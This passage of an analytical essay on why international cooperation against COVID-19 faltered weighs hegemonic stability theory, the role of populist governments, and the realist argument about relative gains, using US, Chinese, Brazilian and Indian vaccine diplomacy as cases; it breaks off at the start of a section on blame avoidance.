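### The exception of the dollar

Carla Norrlöf's *Is COVID-19 the End of US Hegemony?* (2020) examines how a failure to lead affects the leader's own power. She treats the pandemic as a "public bad", a harm that spreads from country to country much as the benefit of a public good does. Unlike most public bads, this one can be partly shut out by closing borders, which gives governments less reason to fight it together. Norrlöf argues that American leadership depends on a healthy population and economy at home, so by mishandling the virus, the United States weakened its ability to supply other public goods.

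Norrlöf found that Washington did lead in one field, finance. In March 2020 investors around the world rushed to get dollars, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, offered to lend them to 14 foreign central banks. The loans peaked at about $450 billion in late May. This was the emergency lending that Kindleberger had wanted from a leader in 1931. Norrlöf thinks it mattered more for American dominance than the failures in health did, although she warned that further mismanagement of the pandemic could endanger even the dollar's position.

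So the United States was willing to lead in finance but not in public health, in the same spring and under the same president. It led in finance because the Federal Reserve could make the loans without a vote in Congress and got the money back with interest, and because a dollar shortage abroad would have hurt American markets within days. Politicians decided whether to send money to the WHO, and the benefits of doing so were slower and harder to see.

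### What changed in January 2021

The best available test of the theory came when Joe Biden replaced Trump on 20 January 2021. The United States had the same wealth and laboratories as before, but its government now wanted to lead. The test is imperfect because vaccines were becoming available at the same time and leaders everywhere faced new choices.

Biden cancelled the withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, and the next day his administration said it would join COVAX. In February he promised COVAX $4 billion, much more than any other government had given. But Congress had approved that money in December, in a law that Trump signed, so the pledge was not purely the result of a change of president.

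The administration took longer to share doses. In March it agreed to lend Mexico and Canada about 4 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which US regulators had not authorised. On 26 April, a week after every American adult had become eligible for vaccination, it said it would share up to 60 million more of them. It did not start to give away vaccines that Americans were using until June, when it also started to buy 500 million doses for poorer countries, of which it planned to deliver 200 million that year. The United States eventually donated more than 600 million doses, more than any other country, but it began to share them in large numbers only when it had plenty.

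| | Trump administration, 2020 | Biden administration, 2021–22 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Gave notice to leave | Stayed and resumed funding | The WHO kept its largest funder |
| COVAX | Declined to join | Gave $4 billion, and later doses | COVAX delivered under half of the 2 billion doses planned for 2021 |
| IMF reserves | Blocked a new issue | Supported it | The issue went ahead in August 2021 |
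| Travel | Barred most Europeans without consulting the EU | Kept that ban until November 2021, then barred most travellers from eight southern African countries | Hardly any improvement |
| Vaccine patents | Opposed a waiver of WTO rules | Backed a waiver in May 2021 | WTO members agreed a much narrower deal in June 2022 |

The IMF reserves are the clearest success, but they are a special case. The United States has enough votes in the IMF to block a new issue of reserves by itself, so the change in Washington was decisive. The United States only had to stop obstructing, without bearing a heavy cost or persuading reluctant followers.

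American willingness to lead achieved less where success depended on other governments. Germany and several other European countries kept opposing the patent waiver after the United States switched to supporting it. COVAX fell behind largely because India, where its main supplier was based, halted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own outbreak.

The travel bans are the strongest evidence against the theory. The United States was among the governments that punished South Africa with travel bans for reporting Omicron, even though its president had promised to restore American leadership in global health. Its willingness to pay didn't last long either. In March 2022, Congress dropped $5 billion for the global response from a spending bill.

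### Does "unwilling" explain anything?

Kindleberger needed the idea of willingness because American power alone could not explain 1929. But this idea lets the theory fit almost any outcome, because we can call the leader willing whenever countries cooperate and unwilling whenever they don't. Willingness can help explain cooperation only if we can tell whether a leader is willing before we know what happened.

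The change of president meets that condition reasonably well, because Biden had promised during the campaign to rejoin the WHO. His stated willingness predicted what he did about the WHO, COVAX and the IMF, but not how long he would keep vaccine doses at home or that he would ban travellers from southern Africa.

The word "unwilling" seems to cover two things. One was the Trump administration's hostility to international organisations, which ended when Trump left office. The other was a determination to look after voters at home first, which Trump shared with Biden and with the German government that blocked mask exports. Hegemonic stability theory explains neither. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) gives further reason for doubt, finding that what states contribute to international order does not necessarily follow from how powerful they are.

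To explain why a leading power is unwilling to lead, we have to look at its domestic politics. Kindleberger complained in 1988 that the American presidential election was diverting attention from the country's international responsibilities. The pandemic also reached the United States in an election year, and Saideman believed that Trump played down the virus because he was counting on a strong economy to win a second term.

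### The second American withdrawal

Trump again ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In June 2025 his administration also said it would stop funding Gavi, the vaccine alliance. There was no shortage of masks or vaccines this time, so inability can hardly explain these decisions.

Other governments have kept the institutions going, but with less money. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without the United States and raised their dues by 20 percent. They also cut the organisation's planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. China promised $500 million over five years. Even if all of that is new money, it comes to $100 million a year, compared with roughly $450 million a year from the United States in 2018–19. Gavi asked donors for $11.9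 billion over five years, and they pledged a little over $9 billion.

This looks a lot like the broad group of modest contributors that Stone and colleagues expect around a weaker leader, although their model concerns a leading state that has become smaller, whereas the United States has left. It also supports Keohane's view that institutions can survive without the power that did most to build them.

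There is still no sign of a new leader. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) calls China "both unable and unwilling" to take over that role in the world economy, and describes coalitions of small and middle-sized countries as more promising. In health, such countries have kept an existing organisation open. Raising billions of dollars within weeks of an outbreak would be much harder, because they would have to agree on who pays while each was trying to protect its own people.

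## Did nationalist-populist governments cause the failure?

The United States, India, Brazil and Russia had the most recorded infections by October 2020. Internationale Politik's *The Populists and the Pandemic* (2020) counts all four governments as populist. Many observers concluded that populism had made the pandemic worse, but these are also four of the world's ten most populous countries, so they would come near the top of almost any list of totals. A high number of infections also doesn't show that a government refused to work with others. To blame populists for the weak cooperation, we need a reason why populism would make a government less cooperative abroad, and evidence that it did.

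### Populism and nationalism

Populism, in Cas Mudde's widely used definition, is the belief that politics should express the will of the pure people against the corrupt elite. This belief implies very little about taxes, trade or vaccines, so populists take the rest of their programme from a "host ideology" such as socialism or religious conservatism. Nationalism is the belief that the nation is the community that matters most and that a government should put its own nation first. A nationalist can have great respect for experts and elites. The two beliefs combine easily because populists can use the national border to define who "the people" are.

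In *Populist governance and populism's host ideology in the fight against COVID-19*, Panizza and Sazo (2026) compare Brazil and Mexico to try to separate the effects of populism from those of its host ideology, the broader ideology it is combined with. Both countries are large, middle-income federal democracies, and both had populist presidents who had recently finished their first year in office when the pandemic began. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro was on the radical right, while Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador was on the left and spoke for the poor against a "power mafia". Both played down the virus. But Bolsonaro refused to follow WHO guidelines, while López Obrador said his government was following the science, and his chief epidemiologist did not reject the WHO's advice outright. This suggests that populism alone does not determine how a government treats the WHO. However, the study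 does not include a similar country with a non-populist president, so it cannot show how much populism mattered in either case.

### How populism could weaken cooperation

Populism may have reduced cooperation by leading governments and voters to discount information from international bodies. They often cannot judge a distant danger themselves, so they rely on these bodies for cues. For example, American presidents gain more popularity at the start of a military dispute if the UN Security Council has approved their action. But populists see international bodies as part of the elite and think their statements deserve little weight, even welcome ones.

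Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new virus is dangerous, and then the WHO raises the alarm. If the government believes that the WHO raises the alarm in 80 percent of dangerous outbreaks and 20 percent of harmless ones, it should now put the chance at 50 percent. If it believes the WHO would have raised the alarm whether or not the virus was dangerous, its estimate should stay at 20 percent. Distrust also weakens public criticism. A leader who has told voters that the WHO is corrupt loses little when the WHO criticises him, and may even gain.

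Populists also resist giving international bodies authority. Cooperation often requires governments to let these bodies decide a few things, such as whether inspectors may visit. Populists object that nobody elected international officials, so they have no right to overrule the people. But when Mikael Madsen and colleagues surveyed people in five European countries, respondents objected more to the content of an international court's ruling than to its overruling a national court. Populists might likewise accept international authority when they like the results.

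The remaining mechanism is objections to who gains from an agreement. Populists suspect that elites negotiate agreements for their own benefit, so a global vaccine fund can look like a scheme to enrich drug companies and officials. Populists who are also nationalists dislike agreements that benefit foreigners, but that objection comes from their nationalism, and a nationalist government on good terms with its own elites would share it. Vaccine hoarding is therefore poor evidence of populism. Ignoring the WHO's advice, withholding data from it or leaving it would be much better evidence.

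### Brazil abroad

Brazil under Bolsonaro fits the mechanisms about information and authority well. In April 2020 his foreign minister, Ernesto Araújo, wrote that giving the WHO more power would be a step towards global communism. In June Bolsonaro threatened to withdraw Brazil from the WHO, though he never did. At the WTO, Brazil opposed India and South Africa's proposal to waive vaccine patents, even though it had long argued for cheaper medicines. Bolsonaro also suggested that China had created the virus in a laboratory as a weapon.

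Brazil, however, passed up vaccines instead of hoarding them. It joined COVAX in September 2020 but ordered only enough doses for 10 percent of its population, the minimum, when it could have asked for up to 50 percent. For months, the government did not answer Pfizer's offers of up to 70 million doses. In October, Bolsonaro overruled his health minister, who had agreed to buy 46 million doses of a Chinese vaccine. A nationalist who trusted the science would have bought as many doses as he could. Bolsonaro's distrust of experts and his quarrel with the state governor who backed the Chinese vaccine seem to explain these decisions better than any wish to put Brazilians first.

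Researchers often compare Bolsonaro with Donald Trump. Both contradicted their own health officials, attacked the WHO and promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that does not work against COVID-19. In May 2020 the United States sent Brazil 2 million doses of the drug, the same week it barred most travellers from Brazil. The shipment fits the idea that populists prefer deals with like-minded leaders to working through international bodies.

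A weakness of this comparison is that researchers chose the two countries partly because the pandemic had gone so badly in them. Studying two bad cases can show how populism might do harm, but not whether populists usually behave this way or whether other governments behaved better.

### Responses at home and cooperation abroad

Nearly all broader comparisons measure how governments controlled the virus at home. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism* (2020), 12 of the 17 populist leaders then in power took the virus seriously. The institute judged leaders mainly on policy, such as whether they had hidden statistics, failed to lock down as cases rose or fired officials who wanted stronger measures. The five who played down the virus were Trump, Bolsonaro, López Obrador, Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. Of the other 12, five responded in ways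 the institute called illiberal, such as taking sweeping emergency powers or using the rules against opponents. Meyer's *Did countries with populist leaders suffer more from COVID?* (2021) later found more cases and deaths both under leaders who had played down the virus and under those whose response was serious but illiberal.

The Kiel Institute's *Populist governments hedge power in Corona Crisis* (2020) similarly reports that populist governments, with few exceptions, adopted much the same containment measures as others. They may have been slower, however. Bocconi University's *Populist Governments Lagged Behind in the Fight on COVID* (2020) summarises a study of 94 countries by Kerim Can Kavakli, in which populist governments trailed the rest by 20 points in mid-March but had more closures than the rest by May.

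A year later, one of the Kiel researchers reached a harsher verdict. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) covers 42 countries week by week through 2020, 11 of them under populist governments. Deaths were 17.6 percent above normal in the populist countries and 8.2 percent above normal in the others. Bayerlein and colleagues also concluded that populists had responded more weakly, but this depends on an adjustment. Populist governments scored higher on the original index of health measures, which runs from 0 to 100. The researchers then subtracted a score for violations of democratic standards, because they thought some measures served to entrench the government rather than protect health. A government with 70 for its measures and 40 for violations therefore ends up with 30, even if its harsh lockdown kept people apart. After this subtraction, populists averaged 37.6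 and the others 44.4.

The difference in deaths does not depend on this adjustment, but it is based on few countries. There were no figures for India, and those for Turkey covered only Istanbul. Which governments count as populist also matters, because Britain and Italy both had many deaths in 2020. Bayerlein and colleagues include Britain and leave out Italy, while the Blair Institute does the reverse.

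A more basic problem for judging cooperation is that the index counts controls on international travel as part of a strong response, so a government scores higher for closing its border even if the WHO has advised against it. Internationale Politik cites some evidence that populists were slower than others to respond overall but faster to close borders. Those early closures would raise their scores on the index.

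A government's record at home can also differ sharply from its record abroad. The Blair Institute praised the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, for locking down before anyone had died, but his government was among those blocking mask exports. López Obrador told Mexicans to keep going to restaurants, while his diplomats sponsored a UN resolution, supported by nearly every member state, that called for fair access to vaccines.

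| | Cooperated on this occasion | Did not cooperate on this occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Took the virus seriously at home | India, which exported vaccines in early 2021 | Czech Republic, which blocked mask exports in March 2020 |
| Played it down at home | Mexico, which sponsored the UN resolution in April 2020 | United States, which declined to join COVAX in September 2020 |

### India's vaccine exports

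India's early vaccine exports are hard to explain if populism caused the failure. Narendra Modi, India's Hindu nationalist prime minister, appears on most lists of populists. The country's Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. India began vaccinating its own people on 16 January 2021 and sent its first doses abroad four days later, to Bhutan and the Maldives. Brazil received 2 million doses that month after Bolsonaro wrote to Modi asking for them.

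By mid-April about 66 million Indian doses had gone to some 95 countries. Nearly 11 million were gifts, about 20 million went through COVAX and 36 million were commercial sales. In late March an Indian diplomat told the UN that India had sent more doses abroad than it had given to its own people. By then the United States had agreed to lend about 4 million.

These exports were only partly generous. More than half were sales, some fulfilled contracts that the Serum Institute had already signed, and India was competing with China for influence over its neighbours. They were still a form of cooperation, which does not have to be selfless. A nationalist-populist government let scarce doses leave the country while most Indians were still waiting, which contradicts the theory that populists always refuse to benefit foreigners.

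Then a new wave of infections reached India. New cases rose from about 11,000 a day in mid-February to more than 400,000 a day in early May. The government stopped most vaccine exports in late March, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. COVAX had planned to ship at least 170 million doses by mid-May but had shipped about 65 million.

Almost any government would probably have stopped exports in this situation. The EU had introduced controls on vaccine exports in January, when its members' need was much less urgent. But populism may have contributed indirectly, through how India's government handled the virus at home. Modi declared in January that India had brought the virus under control, his government ordered too few doses for its own people, and he addressed huge election rallies in April as cases soared. If this overconfidence made the wave worse, it also made the export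 halt longer.

### Did populists do special damage to institutions?

The main objection to blaming populists is that other governments also put their own people first, as Germany did with masks and the EU with vaccines. One reply is that these governments still funded the WHO and COVAX, whereas populists attacked those institutions.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Global Governance under Populism*, Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) examined whether populists give international bodies less scientific information. They counted how many of 252 health and environmental statistics in a World Bank database were missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. When a populist took office, three or four more were missing. The increase appeared in figures that governments report directly, but not clearly in those that outsiders estimate, and it did not appear in economic data. This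 pattern makes a general decline in the civil service a less likely cause. The result held when Carnegie and colleagues controlled for nationalism, which suggests that distrust of experts has its own effect.

But the effect is small, and three or four missing statistics would not seriously hamper the WHO. Annual statistics are also very different from urgent reports of an outbreak, and the data end before COVID-19. The most damaging delays in sharing information at the start of the pandemic were in China, and neither the Blair Institute nor Bayerlein and colleagues list its government as populist.

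The clearest damage came from the American decision to leave the WHO. But Trump was the only one of the Blair Institute's 17 populists to give notice of leaving in 2020, so it is hard to tell whether populism or American politics in particular caused the decision. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whom many scholars also call a populist, announced in February 2025 that his country would leave too. That makes populism a more plausible cause, although Milei was following Trump's example.

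A populist's effect on international institutions also depends on how powerful the populist's country is. The WHO could easily manage without Nicaragua's money, but not without the United States'. Arias, Carnegie and Clark found that populist governments were more likely than others to send underqualified representatives to the UN, but only if they led powerful states. A few populists leading powerful countries might therefore do a lot of harm, even if the average populist government is not much worse than any other.

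### Why some populists compromise

Populists often cooperate with the same foreigners and institutions they denounce at home. *Neoclassical realist theory of populist foreign policy* (Meibauer, 2025) explains this first by a country's position in the world. A country that depends on others for money or security is soon hurt by picking fights, so even a populist leader has to compromise. A rich country without immediate threats can be more confrontational. How confrontational its government becomes depends on how deeply the leader believes in populist ideas and how much control he has gained over the state. Gaining that control, for example by taking personal charge of diplomacy or replacing experienced officials with loyal ones, usually takes years.

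Meibauer points out that Bolsonaro criticised China during his election campaign but kept working with it in office. China was Brazil's largest export market, and in January 2021 Brazil began its vaccination campaign with the Chinese vaccine that Bolsonaro had refused to buy. In Trump's first term, his own officials resisted him, and he tried to replace them with people who shared his views.

Meibauer's theory fits several events of the pandemic, though he does not discuss COVID-19. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's budget and recovery fund because the money came with conditions on the rule of law. They gave way a month later in return for assurances about how the EU would apply the conditions. Both countries stood to receive large sums, so they could not hold out for long. The United States had much more freedom to defy the WHO, since no other country could punish it for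 leaving. India's rivalry with China gave Modi a reason to send vaccines to neighbouring countries.

But like the idea of an unwilling leading power, the theory is easy to fit to events afterwards. Meibauer admits that a leader's commitment is hard to measure, because researchers have to infer it from the leader's words and actions. He presents the theory as one that others still need to test.

### What a proper test would need

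No study has yet shown across many countries whether populist governments cooperated less against COVID-19 than similar governments without populist leaders. Such a study would have to measure international conduct directly, using records such as export bans, travel bans against WHO advice, late reports of outbreaks, unpaid dues, and vaccine doses reserved but not needed. It would also have to compare governments that had the same choices, because Nicaragua could not hoard vaccines on the American scale and few countries could have exported as many as India did.

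Researchers would need to score populism and nationalism separately, using evidence from before 2020, so that an attack on the WHO does not count both as a sign of populism and as a result of it. They could also study countries where a populist left office during the pandemic, such as the United States in January 2021, Israel that June and the Czech Republic that December. Vaccine supplies were growing everywhere at the time, so they would need to compare each country with similar ones whose government stayed the same.

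The small number of populist governments makes any result uncertain. About 40 percent of the world's governments restricted medical exports in April 2020. If populism made no difference, we would expect about 7 of the 17 governments that the Blair Institute classed as populist to have done so. Even if 10 had, chance alone would produce a number at least that high about one time in eleven. A study that combined several kinds of conduct over two or three years would be more likely to detect a real difference.

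The study would also have to report the difference both with and without an adjustment for the severity of each country's epidemic. Adjusting seems fair because any government is likely to keep vaccines at home when its hospitals are full, so India in April 2021 would be compared only with other countries in a similar crisis. But if Modi's overconfidence helped to fill India's hospitals, the adjustment would hide part of the harm that populism did.

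## Did the United States and China each fear the other would gain more?

Populism can explain only part of how the United States and China behaved, because scholars do not usually class China's government as populist, and American rivalry with China outlasted Trump's first term. Realists, who think insecurity drives most of what states do, argue that each country could turn down a deal that would benefit both because it feared what the other would do if it gained more.

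### How a good deal can look bad

The argument comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide for its own safety. Waltz argued that when two insecure states consider a deal that would benefit both, they ask which will gain more, because that state may later use its advantage to harm the other.

Joseph Grieco developed this idea in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to Keohane and others who thought the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating. If they were right, institutions that expose cheats should make cooperation much easier. Grieco answered that a state may refuse a deal even if it is sure its partner will keep it. He wrote the value of a deal to a state, U, as

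U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a state would gain 5 from a deal and its rival would gain 8, a gap of 3. If k is 0.5, the state subtracts half the gap, values the deal at 3.5 and accepts. If k is 2, it subtracts twice the gap, values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though the deal would leave it 5 better off. The state refuses once k exceeds about 1.67, which is its own gain divided by the gap.

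Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that this formula is milder than Grieco's own summary of realism, in which a state stays out of any arrangement that benefits its partners more. He also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal, which matters a lot in a pandemic. Suppose that without a deal the virus would leave both countries 6 worse off than today. Refusing is then worth −6, so even a state with a k of 2 should accept the deal, which is worth −1 to it.

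Under this formula, a state can prefer to let the disease spread if the virus would hurt its rival more. If the state would lose 6 and its rival 12, a state with a k of 2 values refusing to cooperate at +6. Only an extremely hostile government would reason that way, so a k as high as 2 is probably rare in public health.

### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might care about relative gains but showed that this matters mainly when there are only two states. Suppose a state has ten rivals and makes the same deal with just one of them, so that it gains 5, that rival gains 8, and the others gain nothing. The state has gained more than nine of its ten rivals, and more than the rivals' average of 0.8. If it refuses and the others make deals among themselves, it falls behind.

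In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) replied to Snidal that states compare percentage gains, and that new states usually appear because an old one breaks up. Under those assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation among many states. Grieco also thought Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not depend on those assumptions.

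For COVID-19, it matters more that the United States worried about China far more than any other rival. Averaging over ten rivals makes little sense for a government focused on one, and Snidal himself accepted that relative gains could affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. His result is much more useful for the other 190 or so countries, few of which had any reason to refuse a health agreement because it might shift the balance of power.

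Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Caparrós and Finus think virus control is closer to an assurance game. This is what happens when Grieco's k is added to their two-player example, in which a joint effort brings each country 130, an effort made alone brings 10 and low effort always brings 70:

| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Value of a joint effort | Value of slacking while the other makes the effort | How likely the other's effort must be before it is worth joining in |
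|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 70 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | 130 | 100 | More than 75% |
| 1 | 130 | 130 | No likelihood is enough |
| 2 | 130 | 190 | No likelihood is enough |

With a k of 0.5, neither country gains by slacking if it is sure the other will make the effort, but each needs more reassurance before it will do the same. If k is above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So concern about relative gains could have made two nervous governments harder to reassure, even if neither was hostile enough to want the other to suffer.

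### Which benefits could a rival turn into power?

The formula does not explain where k comes from. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states care about gaining more than others because of their circumstances, not simply because they have a taste for it. The gap is dangerous if a partner could use its extra gains to build up its forces and attack, but it matters much less if the partner would lose more from a war than it could gain. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains, concern about relative gains then results from how dangerous a state's surroundings are.

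In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about gaps in gains. One such reason may be influence over other governments, which a country can lose without a threat of invasion.

Powell's test gives different answers for different parts of the pandemic response.

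| What countries could share | Could a rival turn it into power? |
|---|---|
| Outbreak data and virus sequences | Hardly, because every country uses them for the same defensive purpose |
| Masks and ventilators | Hardly, because hospitals need them at once |
| Finished vaccines | A little, by helping the rival's economy reopen sooner |
| Vaccine technology | Possibly, because the skills and factories last and can make other products |
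| Credit for supplying other countries | Possibly, if those countries return the favour in diplomacy |

By this test, fear of relative gains poorly explains why China was slow to share information in January 2020. Earlier data would have saved lives in the United States without making the country any more dangerous to China.

Vaccine technology fits the theory of relative gains better. In July 2020, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who had, among many other things, probed the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna later refused to hand over its vaccine's core technology as a condition of selling it in China. But the company was protecting its business, and would probably have refused the same request from Canada. The contest to supply other countries is therefore the best place to look for concern about relative gains.

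### Where the vaccines went

By September 2022, China had sold 1.91 billion vaccine doses abroad and donated 284 million. In *The political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative*, Vadlamannati and Jung studied deliveries up to August 2021 to 108 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Countries where Chinese companies had invested more in Belt and Road projects from 2013 to 2019 were more likely to receive Chinese vaccines. When two countries differed by a typical amount of investment, the one with more had 58 percent higher odds of receiving them.

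The link between investment and receiving Chinese vaccines is real but fairly weak. If we pick one country that received the vaccines and one that did not, we can identify the recipient from investment alone about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Need also mattered, as poorer countries and those with more COVID-19 deaths were more likely to receive vaccines. Less democratic countries were also more likely to receive them. Latin America bought 49 percent of the doses China sold but received only 11 percent of its donations. Most donations went to sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

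Vadlamannati and Jung interpret the pattern as China pursuing its strategic interests, which is probably right. But a country can pursue a strategic interest without trying to gain more than its rival. The pandemic had stopped work on many Belt and Road projects, and China had good reason, regardless of the United States, to want its partners healthy enough to restart the projects and repay their loans.

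*Preserve, Pressure, Protect, and Peel* (2025) comes closer to testing for rivalry, because it compares where the United States and China sent vaccines in 2021 and 2022. A government could use vaccines to preserve its existing partnerships, put pressure on opponents, protect people in need, or peel countries away from its rival. Using statistics and interviews, the study concludes that the United States mostly sought to protect people in need and peel countries away from China, while China sought to pressure opponents, preserve its partnerships and protect people in need.

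Peeling, or trying to win over a rival's partners, is the clearest sign of concern about relative gains, because a government that does it cares about what its rival loses. Pressure can have a similar purpose. The study examines Paraguay and Nicaragua, both long-standing allies of Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Paraguay stayed with Taiwan and received American doses. Nicaragua switched its recognition to China in December 2021, and Chinese vaccines arrived within days. The timing does not prove that Nicaragua switched in return for vaccines, since its government was already on bad terms with Washington. But China clearly wanted other countries to notice the reward.

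Both powers also sent vaccines where people needed them, so competition was only one of their motives. The United States sent 88 percent of its donated doses through COVAX, according to Vadlamannati and Jung, while China delivered most of its donations directly. COVAX was meant to divide vaccines fairly, so using it gave the United States less control over who benefited and less of the credit. A government that cared only about beating China would probably have delivered more doses itself.

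### Do voters care who gains more?

Leaders may also worry about relative gains because their voters do. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, researchers ran a survey experiment with 1,733 Americans. Some read about a plan to lift limits on imports from China, which would benefit people in both countries. Others read about the same plan for an unnamed "Country X". Half of each group also read that the foreigners would gain much more than Americans. Everyone then rated the plan from 0 to 6.

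Learning that the Chinese would gain more lowered average support by 0.71 points. For Country X, the drop was only 0.29, which could have been chance. Grieco's formula predicts a larger drop for a rival if k is higher for a rival.

The formula failed in the other half of the experiment, which proposed import limits that would benefit Americans and hurt foreigners. Some people were also told that the foreigners would lose much more than Americans gained. On Grieco's account, this should have raised support for limits that hurt China, because a larger Chinese loss widens the American lead. Instead, it lowered support by 0.57 points for China and 0.80 for Country X. Many people explained that they did not want to make others suffer.

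The experiment was about trade and used an online sample of Americans, so we can't infer from it what either government was thinking two years later. But it suggests how voters might see vaccine sharing. Declining to send doses to a rival probably feels more like passing up a shared benefit than like causing harm, so voters' sympathy might not be strong enough to outweigh their dislike of the gap. They might feel differently if refusing meant that people would visibly die.

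### A contest that both sides lost

Both the United States and China became less popular in 2020, at least in rich countries. If they were competing for influence, each should have gained when the other looked bad. In *The soft power cost of COVID-19 in OECD countries*, Thomas, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Pew Research Center surveys to compare opinion in 12 countries in the summer of 2020 with the average for 2017 to 2019. On a scale from 0 to 4, China's rating fell by 0.35 and the United States' by 0.26. Russia's rating fell by only 0.03, and people associated Russia much less with the pandemic.

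How much of this was due to COVID-19 is uncertain, especially for China. Its rating was already falling before the pandemic, with a drop of 0.16 in 2019 by the same method. When Thomas and colleagues allowed for the earlier trend, China's loss shrank to 0.17 and the American loss grew to 0.29, so it is unclear which country lost more. These figures are also averages across countries where the changes differed widely. In Australia, China's rating fell by 0.75 and the American rating by 0.34, while in Italy China's rating did not change and the American rating fell by 0.40. The United States is one of the 12 countries, so some respondents were rating their own government.

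The survey result weakens the argument that either power had much to gain from the other's failures, though a realist could fairly reply that governments act on what they fear, whatever the polls later show. The result may not hold for poorer countries, where most of the vaccine diplomacy took place. The survey also ended in August 2020, months before there were any vaccines to give away.

### Friends who quarrelled and rivals who gave

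Fear of a rival's power cannot explain the quarrels over masks inside the EU, where governments sometimes seized supplies bound for other members, according to Think Global Health, a health policy website. Germany had no reason to worry about what Italy would do with more masks, even if, as Grieco could argue, allies also care somewhat about who gains more (k is above zero).

A simpler explanation is that countries wanted the same supplies, and a mask can go to only one hospital. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that whenever states divide something, a larger share for one leaves less for the other. Governments can fight hard over the division because they want the goods, even if they don't care about each other's power. The same was true of vaccines in early 2021, when the United States kept its doses at home and Canada and Mexico had to wait along with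 its rivals.

The theory fits less well with events later in 2021, when rivalry seems to have increased the supply of vaccines. In June, Chatham House's *Vaccine competition may now be the world's best bet* (2021) presented competition as the most promising route left. *Vaccines as contentious connectivity in the Indo-Pacific* (2022), from a Finnish foreign-policy institute, describes the contest in Asia between China and the Quad, a group made up of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. In March 2021 the Quad promised the region at least a billion doses by the end of 2022, though India's halt on exports soon set the plan back.

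China started early, but FIIA, the Finnish institute, explains that the United States and its partners gradually eroded its lead by donating Western vaccines, while China mostly sold its own. Many governments also feared that the Chinese vaccines were less effective. Having two suppliers let governments avoid depending on either and switch if they wanted to. The Lowy Institute's *Towards better vaccine diplomacy* argues that this rivalry was a reason to give more, because a shortage of vaccines weakened the Asian countries that the West needed to balance China.

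So a concern for relative gains can make a government less willing to help its rival but more willing to help other countries. The United States and China were still not cooperating in Keohane's sense, because neither adjusted its policy to help the other. Their competition also had drawbacks that a joint effort might have avoided. Countries that neither power was trying to win over had less to bargain with, and the suppliers became generous only once they had doses to spare.

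### Fear of gains or plain distrust?

Much of what people call great-power rivalry in 2020 looks more like distrust. A distrustful government thinks its partner will break the deal or provide false information, while a government that fears relative gains would refuse even an honest partner. We can tell the two apart by asking what would have changed the government's mind. Inspectors or reliable data would reassure a distrustful government, but a government worried about its partner gaining more would need that partner to accept a smaller share.

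China's handling of outbreak data gave other countries good reason to distrust it. Think Global Health reports that President Xi secretly took control of the response on 7 January 2020, and that China's policy from then on was not to cooperate fully with other countries. China kept withholding important data from the WHO through 2021. American officials would have been right to doubt Chinese figures even if they had no interest in the balance of power.

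The American withdrawal from the WHO is harder to classify, but distrust of the organisation, or anger at it, explains the decision better than concern about relative gains. Trump did sound concerned about relative gains in May 2020, when he complained that China controlled the WHO while paying far less than the United States. But leaving would have given China more influence there and the United States almost none. In Grieco's terms, it lowered the American payoff (V) and probably raised China's (W), so a government that wanted to stay ahead of China should have stayed and spent more.

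The pandemic also made the rivalry worse, so some of the hostility cannot have caused the earliest failures to cooperate. On 15 January 2020, Trump signed a trade agreement with China against the advice of officials who wanted to contain it. He turned against China in mid-March, blaming it for the virus. Over the next ten months, according to Think Global Health, his administration took more measures to contain China than in the previous three years. This supports Powell's view that concern about relative gains rises and falls with circumstances, although here the relationship deteriorated within weeks, when the military balance had hardly changed.

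In December 2022, China abandoned its strict controls and infections surged. The Biden administration offered it American vaccines, which were more effective than China's own against serious illness after two doses. China would have gained far more from this than the United States, so by Grieco's formula Washington should have hesitated and Beijing should have accepted. Washington made the offer anyway, and Beijing declined, saying that it had enough vaccine. Its leaders may have thought that accepting would raise American prestige at China's expense, which would still be a concern about relative gains. But if prestige can count for more than the lives a vaccine would save, the theory needs a way to measure prestige in advance, which Grieco's formula does not provide.

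## Did leaders gain at home by blaming foreigners?

When Trump turned against China in mid-March 2020, the virus was spreading in the United States, tests were scarce, and he faced an election in November. He may have blamed China partly to protect himself politically. China's leaders had a similar motive, because officials there had suppressed news of the first outbreak.

### Blame avoidance and diversion

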